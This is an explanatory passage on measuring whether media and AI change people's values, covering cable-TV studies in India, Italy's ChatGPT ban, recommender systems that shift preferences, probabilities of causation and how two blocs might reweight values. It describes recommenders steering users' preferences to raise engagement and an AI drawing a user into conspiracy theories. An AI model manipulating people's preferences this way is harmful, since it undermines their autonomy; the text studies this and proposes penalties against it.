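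The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster came closer to measuring values in a 2009 study of attitudes to women in rural India. They used a survey of 180 villages, conducted in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages between survey rounds, while 91 had it throughout and 68 never got it. Their regression controlled for fixed differences between women and for changes shared by all of them each year, so the estimate is the extra change that came with cable. This is the same subtraction as in the Fox News table, applied to villages that got cable at different times.

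Women answered questions about whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. Cable reduced the average number of situations in which women accepted a beating by about 0.16. Jensen and Oster also found a weaker preference for sons, lower fertility and more autonomy for women, all within the year that cable arrived. Many scholars had expected these attitudes to change only with education, jobs or property rights.

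Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly reproduced the published results, but found several weaknesses. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six questions as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. Without that question, the effect falls to 0.11 and is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Cable had no detectable effect on the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations, and no appreciable effect on women without education, who made up 54% of the sample.

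The result on autonomy held up better, but it became mixed when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only decisions a woman makes for herself and left out household duties such as shopping. They also argue that 21 newly connected villages are too few to detect effects of this size reliably, so some of the positive findings may be due to chance.

A post on the World Bank's blog Development Impact accused Iversen and Palmer-Jones of playing "fast and loose" with the index of attitudes to beating in their replication, and pointed out that Jensen and Oster had reported effects on the whole index rather than on its parts. 3ie, the research funder that supported the replication, replied on the same blog that it did not see the work as proving or disproving the original. The criticism about the misdescribed question seems the most serious, because it concerns what the women were asked rather than how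 to analyse their answers. The evidence that television changed attitudes among educated women is suggestive, but not strong enough to show that deep-rooted values can shift within a year.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country for about four weeks. During that time, as in the television studies, one population had the technology and a similar one did not.

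Researchers used the ban to study work. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with users in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Its outcomes include weekly activity and learning new skills. According to the paper, users in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the estimate. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a large but brief drop in output, and attributes the recovery to people finding ways around the block.

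There is good evidence for those workarounds. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other countries and found that searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy in the first working week after the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which help people reach blocked sites, also rose on the first working day. The jump in VPN searches faded over the following three days, probably because people had found what they needed.

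None of these studies measured values, and a survey would probably have detected nothing. Suppose a tenth of Italian adults used ChatGPT regularly, half of them got around the block, and four weeks without it would have undone 3 points of its influence on each of the others. Opinion across the country would then have changed by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 points. If researchers had surveyed 1,000 people in Italy and 1,000 in France before the ban and again during it, chance alone would typically have moved the difference-in-differences by about 3 points, twenty times as much.

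Larger surveys wouldn't fix two other problems with the ban. It removed access from people who already had it, so, as in the deactivation trials, an earlier influence may outlast the interruption. The ban was also a political event, and Italians who were angry with the regulator might have changed their views on government or technology because of the ban itself, even if they had never opened ChatGPT. An outage avoids the politics but usually lasts hours, which is long enough to measure a drop in work but far too short to see values change.

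Countries where a company offers no service provide longer gaps in access. But OpenAI's decision not to offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, for example, reflects political conditions that also influence what people there think, so comparing either country with France would violate the parallel trends assumption. Staged releases across otherwise similar countries are more promising, provided that people in the countries still waiting have no close substitute.

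### Three reasons the comparison is harder with AI

Fox News reached a town when its cable company chose to carry the channel, but people choose for themselves whether to use AI, and the reasons for that choice may also change their values. In a hypothetical town, half the adults start using an AI assistant. At first, 40% of each half put growth ahead of conservation. Two years later, 56% of the users and 48% of the non-users do. The share rose 16 points among users and 8 among non-users, so the difference-in-differences is 8 points.

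Suppose many of the users had started using the assistant to look for work after a factory closed, and worry about jobs would have moved the users 11 points towards growth even without it, compared with 5 for the non-users. The difference-in-differences estimate would then include 6 points due to self-selection. The method removes differences that existed at the start, but not the effects of other changes in the users' lives over the same period.

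The second obstacle is spillover. If conversations with users moved the non-users another 3 points, the non-users' 8-point change is 5 points of drift plus 3 of indirect influence, and subtracting it removes part of the assistant's own effect. In general,

difference-in-differences = effect on users + difference in drift − spillover.

In the town this gives 5 + 6 − 3 = 8, although the assistant moved its users by only 5 points and the town as a whole by 4. One error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, and the four survey figures reveal neither. The Indian study has the same difficulty within villages. Among women with no education and no television at home, 38% watched television at least once a week in villages with cable, compared with 7% in villages without it. Comparing homes with and without a set would have missed much of the influence, but comparing whole villages included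 it.

The third obstacle is the shortage of people who have never used AI, which already makes adoption trials harder to run. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users. Billions of people still don't use it, but in richer countries those who have avoided AI may be older, less connected or opposed to it on principle, so their values may change differently from everyone else's. Many of them also see AI output without choosing to, for example in search results.

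### Designs that help

When everyone has access, researchers can look for accidental differences in how easy or useful that access is, as Martin and Yurukoglu did with channel numbers. An AI equivalent might be which assistant came preinstalled on a phone, if buyers chose the phone for other reasons. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) similarly compares courses where students could easily hand their work to AI with courses where this was harder, before and after ChatGPT's release. The paper notes that the tools, students' habits and teachers' rules all changed afterwards, and any of these could alter the effect. Any influence that reached both kinds of course equally would also cancel out in the comparison.

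An organisation that controls access to an AI tool can avoid self-selection. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, did this by estimating the intention-to-treat effect of access to an AI assistant. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% and raised average ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. An employer running such a trial could add a short values questionnaire. However, an assistant for handling complaints would have few occasions to influence anyone's politics, and workers with access can pass on what they learn to colleagues without it.

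Researchers can account for spillover by randomly assigning whole communities. If 20 villages get the assistant and 20 don't, the measured effect includes the influence of conversations between neighbours. Varying the share of people who get access in each village would also separate the direct influence from the indirect one. Suppose that after a year support for growth is 40% in villages without the assistant. In villages where a random half of the residents received it, support is 46% among those residents and 43% among the rest. Spillover then raised support by 3 points among residents who weren't offered the assistant, and comparing neighbours within a village would have found only half of the 6-point effect on those who received it.

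The price is precision, because people in one village tend to think alike. With m people in each village and a share ρ of the variation in opinion lying between villages, a sample is worth its size divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 40 villages of 100 people and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 4,000 people provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference between the two sets of villages rises from about 3 points to nearly 8. Surveying everyone beforehand would narrow it, as would adding villages, which helps much more than interviewing more people in each.

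Few communities would agree to go without a useful tool permanently, but they may accept a delay. A regional government that cannot train every village at once can choose the order by lottery. Villages still waiting then serve as the control group for those that have started.

Villages that already have the assistant make poor controls for villages that get it later, because it may still be changing opinion there. Suppose the assistant moves opinion by 1 point a month for a year, and one group of villages gets it in January and another in July. Both groups move 6 points between July and December, so comparing them shows no effect. Researchers should therefore compare villages that have just got the assistant only with villages that don't have it yet. The same problem could have distorted the Indian estimate if cable was still changing attitudes in the 91 villages that had it throughout.

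A trial that delays access can measure effects only up to the longest wait, so if the last villages get the assistant after a year, the trial can't measure the effects of two years of use. Residents of the waiting villages would also keep whatever chatbots they already have on their phones, so the trial would measure only what this assistant adds to ordinary AI use.

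## Recommender systems: computing how preferences would have moved

If an AI reaches everyone at once, researchers have no unexposed group to observe, but they can try to calculate what such a group would have valued. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees. They fitted a model of how people's preferences change, then used it to estimate how the same people's preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

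### Reading preferences from clicks

A platform never sees its users' preferences. It records each slate, meaning the set of items it offered, and the item the user chose. To get from choices to preferences, the team assumed a rule for how people choose. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The chance that a user chooses an item is proportional to

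(the item's share of the slate) × e^(β × value),

where β measures how predictable the user is. Suppose half the items in Marta's feed match her preference exactly and the other half are at right angles to it. If β is 1, she picks a matching item 73% of the time. If β is 4, she does so 98% of the time.

The rule can also be used in reverse to infer preferences, because a series of choices makes some preferences more likely than others. The team trained a neural network on 7,500 histories, each with ten slates and ten choices. At each step, the network estimated the user's next preference from the history so far, and the choice rule turned that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusted the network until its predictions fitted the recorded choices. To predict well, the network had to learn how earlier slates change later preferences, so the team didn't have to write a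 rule for those changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with the older one, in which researchers apply a ready-made theory of how opinions change to recommendations.

### Replaying the past with a different recommender

Once the network is trained, researchers can use it to predict what a new recommender would do to existing users:

1. The network reads a user's history and estimates their current preference.
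2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The computer draws a choice from the probabilities that the estimated preference implies.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and starts again.

Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of the user's preferences under the new recommender.

The two blocs want to know what members would value now if a different system had been running from the start. A forecast can't answer this harder question because it begins with people the old system has already influenced, and so treats that influence as part of who they are.

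For this question, Carroll and colleagues used two more networks. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second starts from that estimate and simulates the whole period under the other recommender. Nobody observes what users would have chosen under the other recommender, so the team had no examples of it to train on. They trained the second network to reconstruct users' actual choices from their estimated initial preferences, then gave it slates from the other recommender.

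This procedure recovers a user's starting preference but not the rest of their state of mind, such as what they expected to see next. In the team's tests, its estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

### Natural shifts and safe shifts

To measure a recommender's influence, the researchers also had to decide what to compare it with. Ideally, they would compare its users with people who could see and take in all the available content and chose freely. That comparison is impossible, so they used a recommender that picks items at random, which at least cannot steer anyone. They call the changes users would go through with this random recommender "natural preference shifts."

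Natural shifts are one example of what the researchers call safe shifts, changes they trust not to be especially harmful. Another is for users to keep their starting preferences. If a recommender moves people far from both, the researchers advise investigating it rather than assuming it has done harm.

To measure how far a recommender has moved someone, the team looked at the items the person chose and compared their value under two preferences:

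D = Σₜ (value of item t under the current preference − value of item t under the safe preference).

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preference to 270° on the circle and now shows them items at 270°, but with random slates their preference would have been 90°. Each item is worth 1 under their actual preference and −1 under the preference they would have had, so each adds 2 to D, the maximum.

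The team then trained recommenders with a penalty for leaving the safe shifts. Let E be an item's value under the user's current preference, E₀ its value under the starting preference and Eₙ its value under the natural one. If the penalties have weights a and b, the recommender maximises the total of

E − a(E − E₀) − b(E − Eₙ) = (1 − a − b)E + aE₀ + bEₙ.

The team set both weights to a third, which gives all three values equal importance. The recommender then does best by showing items that people like now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked if nobody had steered them.

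### What happened to the simulated users

The team tested all of this on simulated users, because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing the true ones. The users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. Under this rule, they tended to move towards preferences they expected their feed to satisfy.

Users started with preferences around 130°. The researchers made users more predictable near 80° and most predictable near 270°. With random slates, most users drifted towards 80°, but a recommender could get more engagement by moving them to 270°, because predictable users are easier to please. The researchers created this incentive deliberately and acknowledge that real platforms may not always have one.

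They compared recommenders that maximise the value of the next choice with recommenders that maximise total value over the long run. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, measured by three different preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
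| Next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty pleased its users most, but only after changing their preferences. Its items were worse than nothing when judged by the preferences users would have developed with random slates. The penalty largely solved this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper describes that reduction as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

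These results come from calculations that used the true rules of the simulation, which nobody would have for real people. When the team used the trained network instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly, but its estimates of how far each one had moved people were much less accurate. For the long-run recommender without a penalty, the network estimated a gap between current and natural value of 5.58 − 2.05 ≈ 3.5, about 40% of the true gap of 7.49 − (−1.09) ≈ 8.6. With the penalty, it estimated a gap of 1.5, about twice the true gap of 0.7.

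A company choosing between two recommenders may need only to rank them by influence. But the blocs want to know how many of the 12 points the assistant caused, and an estimate that captured 40% of the true influence would show 4 points when the assistant had caused 10. One likely reason for the error is that the network had learned from recommenders that showed mostly random or varied slates, so it had seen few users whom a recommender had steered steadily in one direction.

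### Tests on real users

No published study appears to have checked this method against the preferences of real people. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing preferences leaves work with real human data for the future. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) builds models of preference change from psychological research but also leaves estimating them from real data to later work.

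Some researchers have replaced hand-written simulated users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 AI agents browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. The agents came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This matches a known effect in people, who often come to like what they see repeatedly. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human psychology, so the agents may have been reproducing a finding from that writing. *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

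Experiments with real users of recommenders are common, but they mostly measure what people do on the platform. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed its usual recommendations to 95% of customers and a list of popular products to the other 5%. The usual recommendations led to more searches and clicks and made purchases more likely. That could happen without any change in taste, since a good recommender helps people find furniture they already wanted.

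Even a lasting change in behaviour may come from the recommender rather than from a change in people's preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after it ended. The paper attributes the lasting effect to the recommender, which learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed their feeds. If the researchers had looked only at clicks, they might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's preferences.

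A platform could test the computed baseline by giving randomly chosen users a random feed for several months, surveying everyone's preferences before and after, and checking whether the model had predicted the random-feed group's answers. If it had, researchers would have more reason to trust the model where they can't run a trial. The main difficulty is that people might soon stop using a platform with a random feed.

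### Two rules that fit the same data

A computed baseline depends on the assumed rules for how preferences change, and data from the past may not show which rules are right. Suppose 40% of a region's residents favour growth, and a recommender fills 70% of their feed with items that favour it. Support rises to about 46% after one year and 52% after two. Consider two rules that could explain this:

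- **Drift:** support rises by 6 points a year, whatever people see.
- **Feed:** each year, support closes 22.5% of the gap between its current level and the share of growth items in the feed.

The drift rule gives support of 46% and then 52%, and the feed rule gives 46.8% and then 52%, a difference too small for an ordinary survey to detect. If the recommender were replaced with a feed in which half the items favour growth, support would still reach 52% under the drift rule, so the recommender caused none of the change. Under the feed rule, support would reach only about 44%, so the recommender caused about 8 points of the 12-point rise.

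Carroll and colleagues reply that their network learns the rules from data, and that poor assumptions may show up as poor predictions. When they gave the network a wrong version of the choice rule, it predicted users' next choices less accurately. But checking predictions doesn't help when two rules predict the past equally well, as the drift and feed rules do.

Variety in what people have seen would help. If some residents had a feed with 70% growth items and others, chosen for reasons unrelated to their views, had one with 30%, the feed rule predicts that the two groups' views would move apart, while the drift rule predicts that they would rise together. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) formalizes this requirement as positivity. Researchers can correct for a recommender's past choices by giving more weight to people's reactions to items that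 it rarely showed them. If it showed conservation items to growth supporters one time in 20, each of their reactions to those items counts 20 times. If it never showed them any, researchers can't use the logs to learn how those people would have responded.

Logs also begin too late to show what most adults today preferred before any recommender reached them. The 2022 method can estimate what someone preferred when they joined a platform, but other platforms may already have influenced them for years. Estimating their preferences before that influence would require extrapolating well beyond the data.

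### Whether any baseline is neutral

A random feed reflects whatever is in the library, so it isn't neutral. If 60% of the available items favour growth, about 60% of a random feed will too. A feed that shows the newest posts first favours whoever posts most. Applying the feed rule to different baselines therefore gives different estimates of how much the recommender changed people's views.

| Baseline | Support after two years | Points due to the recommender |
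|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their starting preferences | 40% | 12 |
| Random feed, 50% growth items | 44% | 8 |
| Random feed, 60% growth items | 48% | 4 |
| Newest posts first, 65% growth items | 50% | 2 |

Franklin and colleagues explain that no feed could be free of influence, because people always choose within some environment, which behavioural scientists call choice architecture, and it shapes what they come to like as well as what they do. Taking the recommender away puts people in a different environment. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers have compared recommenders with newest-first feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all, and still disagree about which comparison is best. They added that developers should be especially careful about influence in settings where doing nothing is hard to define.

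#### The case for starting preferences

Using people's starting preferences as the baseline avoids having to choose a substitute feed. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) studied a model in which people's preferences move towards content that already roughly suits them. A platform in this model can please a user by repeating one item that they mildly like, because their tastes will adapt to it. They therefore asked whether a platform can offer content that people enjoy without changing them much, and found a mixture that leaves preferences roughly where they were if the library is varied enough. They also showed when a platform can work out someone's starting preferences from their reactions.

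However, using starting preferences as the baseline for measuring cause repeats the before-and-after comparison, which counts every change in preferences as the recommender's effect. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" because people's preferences change routinely. They also warn against a system that actively tries to keep its users the same.

#### Welcome changes

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin argue that comparing a recommender with random slates doesn't show whether it manipulated people, because some people are glad that a platform changed their tastes, perhaps by introducing them to jazz. They conclude that we can only separate welcome changes from manipulation by learning about people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what their preferences should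 be.

This is a good objection to penalising every departure from natural shifts, and the 2022 paper concedes that its method will sometimes penalise safe recommenders. It is a weaker objection to using a baseline to find causes, because the blocs can ask how far the assistant moved people and, separately, whether the members who moved are happy with the change.

#### Why the formula can't decide

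In 2024 Carroll and colleagues went further, arguing that no formula may be able to separate good influence from bad. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. But a nudge makes her energetic, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

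Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as that of Bob, who hated conspiracy theories until the AI showed him some. In both cases, the AI turns someone who rejects its influence into someone who welcomes it. Most people would probably approve of Diana's trainer and disapprove of what happened to Bob. A system that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will treat at least one of them wrongly. Comparing them with a baseline of no AI doesn't help, because the AI changed both people.

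The 2024 paper also shows that judging a system by natural preferences may not prevent influence. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it. If the AI left him alone, he would keep the ambition. An assistant that scores its actions by those natural preferences would therefore push him to write, and once he was a poet he would hate it. The assistant would have changed the preferences that the baseline was meant to protect. The paper also considers a strict rule that people's preferences must evolve exactly as they would have without the system. In most of its examples, the system could obey this rule only by doing nothing.

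### From feeds to assistants

The blocs would find this method harder to use than a video platform would. A recommender chooses from a list, so researchers know what else it could have shown and can imagine it picking at random. An assistant writes its own answers, and random answers to a question about reservoirs would not approximate what members would have experienced without the assistant. There is also no obvious equivalent of a click, since a member who asks three questions about dams may support them, oppose them or be doing homework.

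Using a neutral assistant as the baseline instead of the random feed would hide any influence that it shared with the blocs' own assistant. Neutral assistants can influence people too, as Rahman's neutral chatbots all briefly moved people towards personal values.

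## One group's shift, worked through

We can't observe how the two blocs' values would have changed over the past two years without their assistant. But suppose both surveys went to the same 1,000 members of the bloc that moved towards growth, and recorded who had used the assistant.

| Members | Put growth first at the agreement | Put growth first two years later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
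| 600 users | 240 (40%) | 330 (55%) | +15 |
| 400 non-users | 160 (40%) | 190 (47.5%) | +7.5 |
| All 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 520 (52%) | +12 |

### How many of the 12 points came from AI

Support rose by 15 points among users and 7.5 among non-users, so the difference-in-differences is 7.5 points, or 45 of the 600 users. Those 45 people account for 4.5 points of the whole bloc's 12-point rise, or 37.5% of it.

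As in the television studies, this calculation assumes parallel trends and no spillover, and both assumptions are doubtful here.

Suppose users did pass the assistant's arguments on, and that support would have risen by only 4 points in both groups without any AI. The assistant then raised support by 11 points among users and 3.5 among non-users, so it accounts for 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 8 of the 12 points. Suppose instead that users passed nothing on, but would have gained 3 points more than non-users even without the assistant, because they were already drifting towards growth. The assistant's effect on users then falls to 4.5 points, and its share of the 12 points falls to 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7. Both complications could also occur together.

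| Assumption | Support for growth without AI | Points due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users would have risen 7.5 points, like non-users, and there was no spillover | 47.5% | 4.5 (37.5%) |
| Both groups would have risen only 4 points | 44% | 8 (67%) |
| Users were drifting 3 points faster, and there was no spillover | 49.3% | 2.7 (22.5%) |
| Non-users would have risen 4 points and users 7 | 45.8% | 6.2 (52%) |

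The survey results fit all four rows equally well. In every row, support would have stayed below 50% without AI, so all four lead to the same decision if the weights change only when a majority puts growth first. But if the weights follow the percentage, each row leads to a different target.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If 114 users moved to growth and 24 moved away from it, while 46 non-users moved to growth and 16 moved away, the 7.5-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Even if the assumptions in the first row hold, AI could account for between 11% and 64% of the rise. At the bottom of that range, growth would have won a majority without AI.

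### Did the assistant change Marta's mind?

Marta used the assistant and now puts growth first. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far group percentages can pin down the probability of necessity, here the chance that someone in her position would not support growth without the assistant. Let P₁ be the share of users who put growth first and P₀ the share of non-users who do. If using the assistant is unrelated to the other causes of people's views, then

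(P₁ − P₀) / P₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁,

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With P₁ = 0.55 and P₀ = 0.475, the probability is at least 0.075 / 0.55 = 14% and at most 0.525 / 0.55 = 95%.

The range is so wide because percentages show only the net change. Of the 600 users, 330 put growth first, and 285 would have done so without the assistant. The simplest explanation is that the assistant won over 45 people and lost none, so 45 of the 330 supporters (14%) owe their view to it. But the assistant could also have won over all 315 people who would otherwise have preferred conservation, and driven 270 of the other 285 away from growth. There would still be 330 supporters, but 315 of them (95%) would owe their view to the assistant. The percentages don't rule this out, though nobody would believe that an assistant had reversed the views of 585 people out of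 600.

#### What narrows the range

If the assistant never pushed anyone away from growth, the answer is 14%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that, under this assumption, the probability of necessity is the difference-in-differences effect divided by the share of exposed people who hold the view, here 7.5 / 55. The paper calls the assumption "no backlash", and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". If some people did react against the assistant, 14% is a minimum. Backlash is plausible in the bloc, since some members may distrust a machine that seems to favour growth.

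Jun and Lee apply the method to a reform of political education in Chinese high schools, which provinces introduced in different years. Among the first students to get the new curriculum in provinces that switched in 2007, it raised the share who gave the more trusting answers about the central government by about 15 points, to 79%. If the curriculum made no student less trusting, about 19% of the trusting students gave that answer because of it, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 41%. The 19% estimate also depends on assuming that trust would otherwise have changed by the same number of percentage points in every province. If the odds of trust had changed in the same proportion instead, the figure would be about 33%. The choice between these assumptions doesn't matter for the bloc, because users and non-users both started at 40%, so both give the same baseline.

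Other characteristics measured in the same studies can also narrow the limits, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows. In the bloc, the most useful characteristic is each member's first answer. Among members who began with conservation, 114 of 360 users (31.7%) moved to growth, compared with 46 of 240 non-users (19.2%). Without the assistant, about 69 of the 360 would have moved, so at least 45 of the 114 moved because of it. If Marta is one of the 114, her probability of necessity is between 39% and 100%.

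The first answers also lower the maximum share of all growth supporters whose position could be due to the assistant. Only 10% of the non-users who started with growth abandoned it, so the assistant can have kept at most 24 of the 240 users who started there from doing the same. Adding the 114 users who moved to growth gives at most 138 of 330, or 42%, down from 95%.

A trial combined with a survey of people's own choices can show what neither shows alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented figures for a lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial's control group implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users account for all of those deaths, so both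 of the users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability of necessity, meaning the chance that a user who died would otherwise have lived, is therefore 100%, whereas the trial alone would have suggested 12.5%.

Suppose a trial showed that 440 of the bloc's 1,000 members would put growth first if nobody used the assistant. That total includes the 190 non-users who support growth, so only 250 users would support it without the assistant, not the 285 estimated from the comparison with non-users. At least 80 of the 330 users who support growth would then do so because of the assistant, which raises the minimum from 14% to 24%.

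According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), partial knowledge of what causes what can also tighten the limits. For the bloc, such knowledge might come from logs showing that some users never discussed anything related to growth with the assistant.

### The same problem in court

Courts face a similar problem when someone falls ill after taking a drug or working with a chemical. The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is "more likely than not", and courts have often taken this to mean that the exposure must at least double the risk. Suppose 10 in 1,000 unexposed people get a disease and 20 in 1,000 exposed people do. Half of the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, most of those cases would not have happened without it.

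Users in the bloc are only 1.16 times as likely as non-users to put growth first. Among members who began with conservation, users were 1.65 times as likely to move to growth. Both ratios are below 2, so a court applying the doubling rule would reject the claim that the assistant changed Marta's mind. That could be a mistake, because the rule relies on the minimum probability of necessity, and the true probability may be above 50% even when the risk has not doubled. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative for this reason.

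Schachtman Law, a legal blog, quotes the 1994 edition of the reference manual that American judges use for scientific evidence, which simply gave a relative risk above 2 as the threshold. In the 2011 edition, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis) lists the assumptions behind the rule. The person must resemble the people in the study. The exposure must not protect anyone, which amounts to "no backlash". It must also act independently of other causes. Smoking and asbestos do not, since smoking alone raises the risk of lung cancer about 10 times and asbestos alone about 5 times, but together they raise it 50 to 60 times.

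The assumption that fits values worst is that the exposure caused cases that would never have occurred otherwise, rather than just making them happen sooner. It fails if an assistant persuaded Marta shortly before her brother would have. Green and colleagues note that a defendant who only hastened an injury owes less in damages than one who caused it. By the same logic, the blocs could make any adjustment for AI temporary and check again after a year or two.

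A few courts have accepted weaker statistics from people who could rule out other causes. If genes account for half the ordinary cases of a disease and a patient doesn't carry them, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough. The same reasoning could help the case that AI changed Marta's mind. About 69 of the 114 users who moved would have moved anyway. If 30 of those 69 moved because a factory closed, and Marta's family had no connection to it, she is one of the remaining 84. The assistant moved at least 45 of those 84, or 54%, just over the legal threshold.

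However, ruling out other causes works only if experts know most of them. An expert investigating a worker's emphysema can ask whether the worker smoked, but ruling out known causes achieves little for most birth defects, because their causes are largely unknown. Changes in values are probably more like birth defects in this respect.

### Attributing a heatwave

Climate scientists also deal with single events, since there is only one Earth. They estimate the probability of an extreme event in today's climate, p₁, and in a simulated climate without human influence, p₀. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁. *DADA* (2015) reports that, under realistic assumptions, this fraction can also be read as the probability that human influence was necessary for the event.

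The bloc's whole 12-point rise could be the event. Suppose 1 bloc in 50 would move at least that far in two years without AI, and 1 in 10 with it. The fraction is then 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80%. A rise this large would probably not have happened without AI, but AI did not necessarily cause 80% of the 12 points. If the bloc would have risen 9 points anyway, AI contributed only 3 points but was still necessary for the 12-point rise.

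*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) distinguishes necessary causes from sufficient ones, which would produce the event by themselves. If AI never prevents a shift and there is no confounding, as Tian and Pearl assume, the probability that AI would be sufficient to shift a bloc that had not moved is (0.10 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 8%. AI could therefore be necessary for most of the shifts that occur and still rarely produce one. The 8% is the relevant figure for a regulator deciding whether to restrict assistants. Blocs arguing over a shift that has already happened need the 80% probability that AI was necessary.

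The blocs have no equivalent of a physical climate model from which to calculate p₀. They could count how often similar groups moved this fast before AI, but such shifts are rare and few groups have good records. Even in climate science, results for rare events can depend on what researchers assume about the extremes. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines this problem.

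### What should happen to the bloc's weights

Suppose the bloc's part of the shared target weights growth by the share of members who rank it first, which was 40% when the agreement was made. The principals could now respond in four ways.

They could accept the new values and raise the weight to 52%. The members who hold those values will live with the results, and people's later judgements are often better informed than their earlier ones. But if AI caused most of the change, accepting it rewards whoever steered the members. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging an AI only by people's final preferences leaves it free to influence them, because their initial objections don't count.

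They could hold to the old values and keep the weight at 40%. This removes one motive for manipulation, because nobody gains a larger weight by persuading members. But if AI caused only 2.7 of the 12 points, the target would leave out a 9.3-point change that members would have made anyway. The agreement would represent the people it serves less well the longer it lasted.

They could remove the estimated AI share and set the weight at 47.5%. This most directly answers the complaint that the assistant talked members into growth, and it keeps the changes they would have made without it. But it removes good influence, such as the correction of a mistake, along with bad. It is also hard to defend to individuals. Nobody can identify the 45 supporters it subtracts, so in effect it gives less weight to all 520, including the 190 who never used the assistant.

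Finally, they could ignore the cause and ask whether the change came about fairly. They would check whether the assistant told the truth, presented both sides and disclosed any slant, and whether members would still endorse their new view if they knew how they had reached it. These questions are closer to what makes influence objectionable, and people can often answer them from transcripts without estimating what would have happened otherwise. But the blocs would need to agree on a standard of fairness, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate which changes in values are legitimate. A subtle bias could also pass the test, since most people who used biased writing assistants called the suggestions balanced. If the change fails the test, the principals still have to choose a number.

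The first three responses can miss the level that support would have reached without AI. The table shows by how many points.

| Response | Weight on growth | Error if AI caused 8 points | Error if AI caused 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new values | 52% | +8 | +2.7 |
| Hold to the old values | 40% | −4 | −9.3 |
| Remove the estimated share | 47.5% | +3.5 | −1.8 |

Even a rough estimate therefore has a smaller worst-case error than either extreme, provided the level without AI is the right goal. Someone who thinks members' present views should count, whatever produced them, would not regard 52% as an error.

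While the dispute continues, the assistant could work only on what the bloc wants under both its old and its new values. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which an AI may act only in ways that every version of a person would prefer to its doing nothing. An assistant following that rule might repair an old dam that both growth and conservation supporters want fixed, but not start a new one. If the old and new values agree on very little, though, the assistant can do almost nothing.

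### Who has to prove what

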